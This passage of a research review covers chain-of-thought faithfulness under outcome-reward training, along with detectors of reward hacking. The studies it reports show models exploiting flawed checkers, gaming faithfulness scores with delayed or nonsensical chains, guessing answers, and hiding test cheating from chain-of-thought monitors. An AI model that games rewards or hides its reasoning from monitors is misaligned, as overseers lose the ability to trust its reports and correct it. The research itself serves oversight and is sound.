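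Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests what a reader can work out from the chain. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain wherever it appears word for word, then have a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Both models in the pen example would get 1, because "18/3 = 6 packs, then 6 × 2" leads to 12 whether or not the verifier sees the question.

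Yu and colleagues call SR permissive, because a chain can pass even if it leaves out necessary steps. A low score is more informative, because it means the verifier couldn't work from the chain alone. The choice of verifier made little difference, as scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.97.

### Forty puzzle tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had no earlier training in long reasoning. The researchers trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated problems such as rotating a matrix, solving a small sudoku or finding a shortest path. Each run used 20,000 examples and allowed at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

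CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the chain on those tasks hardly changed the answer. Both scores tended to stay high where they started high. The rank correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

Some of the chains contained no reasoning. The prompt showed the required format with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and by the end of training on one number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote only those three words as its chain. For the small sudoku, the Qwen model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and block contained each digit once, then gave its answer without writing out any deductions.

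A low CIR alone can't show that a model ignores its chain, because the truncation test misses steps that the model uses but doesn't need. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the same model again with a prompt that told it to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either score had ended high, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Useful reasoning thus seems to have survived outcome-only training on tasks where the model needed it and decayed on the others.

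Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57) but had no clear relation to gains in CIR. Only tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points reliably improved on both scores.

The results also varied with the model and the subject. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for the 7-billion-parameter version. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, the same training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome-only training therefore does not always cause the decline, even in small models. The decline may occur mainly in puzzles that a small model can learn to answer by matching patterns.

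Higher scores didn't make the steps correct. The answer to one MATH problem is 4.5, the area of the square where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. After training, the model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. An answer checker gives this full reward. A verifier could also get 4.5 from the model's reasoning without seeing the question.

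### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model couldn't produce useful chains of reasoning on some tasks, so training had nothing to reinforce. They used o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, to write worked solutions to eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. Before the outcome-only training, they fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answers.

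| Worked solutions | Final CIR | Final SR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 | about 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | higher with more solutions |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | higher with more solutions |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | highest, up to about 63% |

Even two examples made a difference, which suggests that the model needed a method more than extra practice. The gain in SR comes partly from the choice of examples, since the researchers had asked o3-mini to write reasoning that a verifier could follow to the same answer.

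The other remedy needs no worked solutions. The researchers added one of the scores to the reward:

R = r + α·SR or R = r + β·CIR,

where r, between 0 and 1, is the reward for the answer. To save computation, they estimated CIR from about ten cuts instead of one at every token. With α or β set to 1, both scores rose, whichever one the reward included, and accuracy ended close to that of ordinary outcome-only training. The added rewards didn't help on tasks that the model could hardly ever solve, because they carry no information about how to solve them.

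### Can a model game these scores too?

When a score is part of the reward, the model is trained to raise it, and both of these scores have obvious weaknesses. A model could raise SR by restating the question in its chain, since the verifier would then have the question either way. Yu and colleagues anticipated this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. Models trained on the ordinary SR reward improved on the stricter version too, so restating the question can't explain the whole gain.

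The stricter test deletes the answer only where the wording matches exactly, so a chain that called the price "a dozen pounds" would still reveal £12. The researchers also looked for signs of better reasoning in the text. Chains from models trained on either score contained concrete steps and explicit calculations more often, though their vocabulary was narrower than after fine-tuning on o3-mini's solutions.

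Concrete steps can still be false. In one example, a model trained with an added reward had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527, which has 27 digits and 17 ones. In its chain of reasoning, the model wrote a 25-digit form containing eight ones, but gave the count as 16.

A model could raise CIR by keeping its answer unpredictable until the end. Suppose Model B already has the answer, £12, from the leaked key. If it first argues for £18 in its chain and switches to £12 in the last line, cutting the chain early may make it answer £18, and its CIR will be high. This misleading chain would earn a higher reward than one that states £12 at the start. Yu and colleagues did not test for delayed answers.

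CIR also rewards a model when its answer depends on nonsense. One model trained on CIR had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of zeros and ones alternate. It listed two long rows of numbers with no visible source, then answered 557, which appears in neither row. No one could predict 557 from the text before the last line, so a chain like this could score well on CIR. With β = 1, a wrong answer with a CIR of 0.9 would earn a reward of 0.9, almost as much as a right answer with a CIR of 0. A right answer with a high CIR earns more than either, and accuracy held up in these runs, so training didn't generally lead to nonsense like this. Longer training or larger models might give a different result.

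### Shortcuts that pay early

Truncation can also help researchers catch a model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem. Its method, TRACE, cuts a chain at several points, samples answers at each cut and calculates their average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the chain kept. If the average reward is 0.1 until 80% of the chain is kept and 1 after that, the score is 0.28. If it is 0.9 from the start, the score is about 0.9.

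The researchers planted flaws in mathematics and programming tasks and trained models until the models exploited the flaws. In one mathematics task, the right answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker also accepted any negative number. One model worked through a counting problem as usual, reached 115,200 and answered −115,200. A monitor that reads the chain of thought finds little wrong with that reasoning. TRACE detects the exploit because the model also gives negative answers when its reasoning is cut off early, and the flawed checker accepts them.

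The researchers labeled each response by testing whether it still succeeded without the flaw. For the disguised answers, they used a stricter test in which they put a wrong answer in the prompt. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with disguised answers, TRACE detected shortcuts with an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter judge model that read the chains. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the judge scored below 0.1. Chain length did not help detect shortcuts, because it changed in similar ways in models that used the flaw and models that didn't.

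TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average for the model before training. A model that has become better at mathematics might also reach answers earlier and be flagged wrongly. In these experiments, models trained without flaws kept low scores, but a larger gain in ability could raise them. TRACE also assumes that exploiting a flaw is much easier than solving the problem. That was true in these experiments, but TRACE would miss a shortcut that took as many steps as an honest solution.

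Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, replaced the reward with the model's certainty. Their method, ConfLens, makes the model answer after each step and calculates how concentrated its probabilities are for the first token of that answer:

C = Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of token i. C is 0 when the model is certain and becomes more negative as its choice spreads over more tokens. High certainty from early in the chain suggests a shortcut. The method requires neither the right answer nor a checker, and it takes one forced answer per step where TRACE takes several.

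These are F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with three kinds of shortcut:

| Detector | Professor's hint | Answer disguised as question number | Checker accepts multiples of 5 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the chain | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| TRACE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3.82 |
| ConfLens | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

If half the responses were shortcuts, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67, so GPT-4o's results are poor. ConfLens matched or beat TRACE here in about a tenth of the time. Both needed labelled examples to set their cut-offs in this comparison, and developers may not have any for an unknown flaw. Looking only at the first token can also mislead, because a model that writes numbers digit by digit may give "1" a probability near 100% while £12 and £18 both remain likely.

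An early answer can be honest. Boppana and colleagues could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions from the start of its chain of thought, because the questions mostly required recall. ConfLens would presumably flag many such answers as suspicious, even though the model knew them. The detectors are better suited to problems known to be hard for the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor responses without shortcuts. They gave two leading reward models a balanced mixture of right and wrong responses, with and without shortcuts. Among the mathematics responses that the reward models accepted, the share with right answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share without shortcuts. In programming, the gap was 7.15 points. The reward models accepted fewer shortcuts when the researchers added a warning to suspicious responses, saying that the text probably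 didn't match the model's internal process. A plain warning worked better than a percentage. The effect of the warnings is consistent with the formal argument about text graders, because they gave the reward models evidence about the model that wrote the response that its chain of thought didn't contain.

### Right answers by guessing

Some shortcuts are visible in a model's written solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in which models guessed a formula, searched for a number or recalled an answer and checked only that it was possible. They call this solution hacking. Their paper is about evaluating finished models, but an answer checker used in training would reward the same solutions.

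The researchers had eleven models attempt competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. A panel of judge models then looked for shortcuts in the 3,528 solutions. The panel attributed 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers to shortcuts, the highest share for any model, and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, the lowest. Among all solutions, including those with wrong answers, the panel flagged 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

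Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because the panel found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had marked. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. If only 5% of solutions used shortcuts, a panel with those error rates would flag about 19%. The experts had labelled solutions to hard problems. On easy problems, the panel flagged so few solutions that its false-alarm rate can't have been much above 2%. Part of the measured increase in shortcuts on harder problems may therefore come from more false alarms.

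What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until their product matched. The researchers class this as a hack because it replaces the intended derivation. But the match proves the answer is correct, since a number has only one prime factorisation. Whether the solution deserves credit depends on what the examiner wanted to measure.

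The researchers also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest version of this prompt, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost accuracy had apparently come from guessing. If the models could have derived most of the answers they had guessed, that share should have risen.

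Training at the leading companies doesn't seem to be making such guessing steadily more common. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts on the same problems. So did versions of Claude Opus up to 4.7, but 4.8 used more shortcuts than 4.7. These companies don't train on outcomes alone, so we can't tell from these results what outcome rewards do by themselves.

### A penalty that reaches the chain

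Training that rewards only answers may still directly influence the chain of thought. For example, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from the original model usually applies to every token, including those in the chain. In its simplest form, the penalty for a passage is β ln(π/π₀), where π is the passage's probability under the current model and π₀ is its probability under the original. With β = 0.02, the penalty for a sentence that has become 100 times as likely is about 0.09.

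In preliminary experiments published in June 2026, a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that training with the KL penalty can teach a model to hide what it does. The team trained open models on programming problems that the models could almost never solve. The prompt described ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them, but they learned to cheat anyway. In three repeated runs, Olmo-3-32B disclosed its cheating in its chain of thought less often when training included the penalty. Qwen2.5-32B often failed to disclose its cheating even without the penalty, and almost always failed to with it.

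A likely explanation is that these cheats required no written planning. Describing them in the chain brought no reward, and the penalty favoured chains that resembled the original model's ordinary problem-solving text. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of undisclosed cheating. Adding a small penalty for chains that didn't match the code made them match, but this requires grading the chain again, with a judge model that could have its own weaknesses.

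The experiments covered three fixed cheats, and a judge model decided whether each chain of thought disclosed them. Leading companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know whether they apply a KL penalty to chains of thought. Even so, a developer who claims not to train on chains of thought should also report any KL penalty that covers them.

### Evidence that outcome rewards help

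Some researchers have found that training with answer rewards makes reasoning more faithful. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models on school word problems. DeepSeek-AI used the first, GRPO, for DeepSeek-R1. The second, DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. At 14 billion parameters, the GRPO and DPO models were about equally accurate (75.5% and 74.0%), but a judge model rated the GRPO model's reasoning quality higher (0.75 against 0.58). The GRPO model also scored higher on a test of whether its chain logically implied a reference explanation (0.49 against 0.31).

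Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO produces reasoning closer to the model's internal decision process, but neither of their measures can support that because both compare texts. The GRPO reward also included points for format and for the numbers in the chain, so the training didn't reward only correct answers. The test had only 200 questions, and without scores for the untrained models we can't tell whether GRPO improved the chains or DPO made them worse. At 3 billion parameters, the GRPO model's accuracy fell to 5.5%.

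Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju provide better evidence in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They trained two small reasoning models with rewards only for correct answers and format. At intervals during training, they planted hints in test questions and had a monitor read the models' chains of thought to decide whether a hint had changed the answer. Their main score multiplies the monitor's accuracy on answers a hint had changed by its accuracy on answers no hint had changed. A monitor that is right about 80% of the first kind and 75% of the second scores 0.6.

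The table shows the average change in this score for both models on science, programming and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early in training, much as Chen and colleagues had found with disclosure in Claude. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from several checkpoints, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. The gains also depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it harder to monitor on programming questions. Tasks that require a model to follow precise instructions helped most, even when the researchers added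 them after other training.

When the researchers looked for the cause of the gains, they found that models became easier to monitor as their responses became less varied and as both the chain and the answer attended more to the prompt. Attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens, mostly fell from the answer to the chain as monitorability rose. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this pattern doesn't support the idea that the models had come to rely more on their chains. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", since a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention hints more often without deriving its answer from the steps.

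A separate test gives some reassurance. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, versions that were easier to monitor also tended to follow the altered conclusion. The link was less consistent for the other model. Also, following an altered conclusion may show only that a model reads the end of its chain before it answers.

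These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. The two teams measured different properties, and a model can mention hints more often without depending any more on its reasoning steps. They also started from different models. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned from long worked reasoning, which is similar to the fine-tuning that prevented the decline on Yu and colleagues' puzzles. Outcome rewards may preserve a model's use of its reasoning much more easily than they create it.

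Models may use their chains when they need them, but training on harder problems does not always strengthen the habit. Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model for 400 steps on either easy or hard mathematics problems. Its average monitorability score was 0.39 after the easy problems and 0.21 after the hard ones, which it was already prone to fail. They suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for the reward to teach it a consistent way of reasoning.
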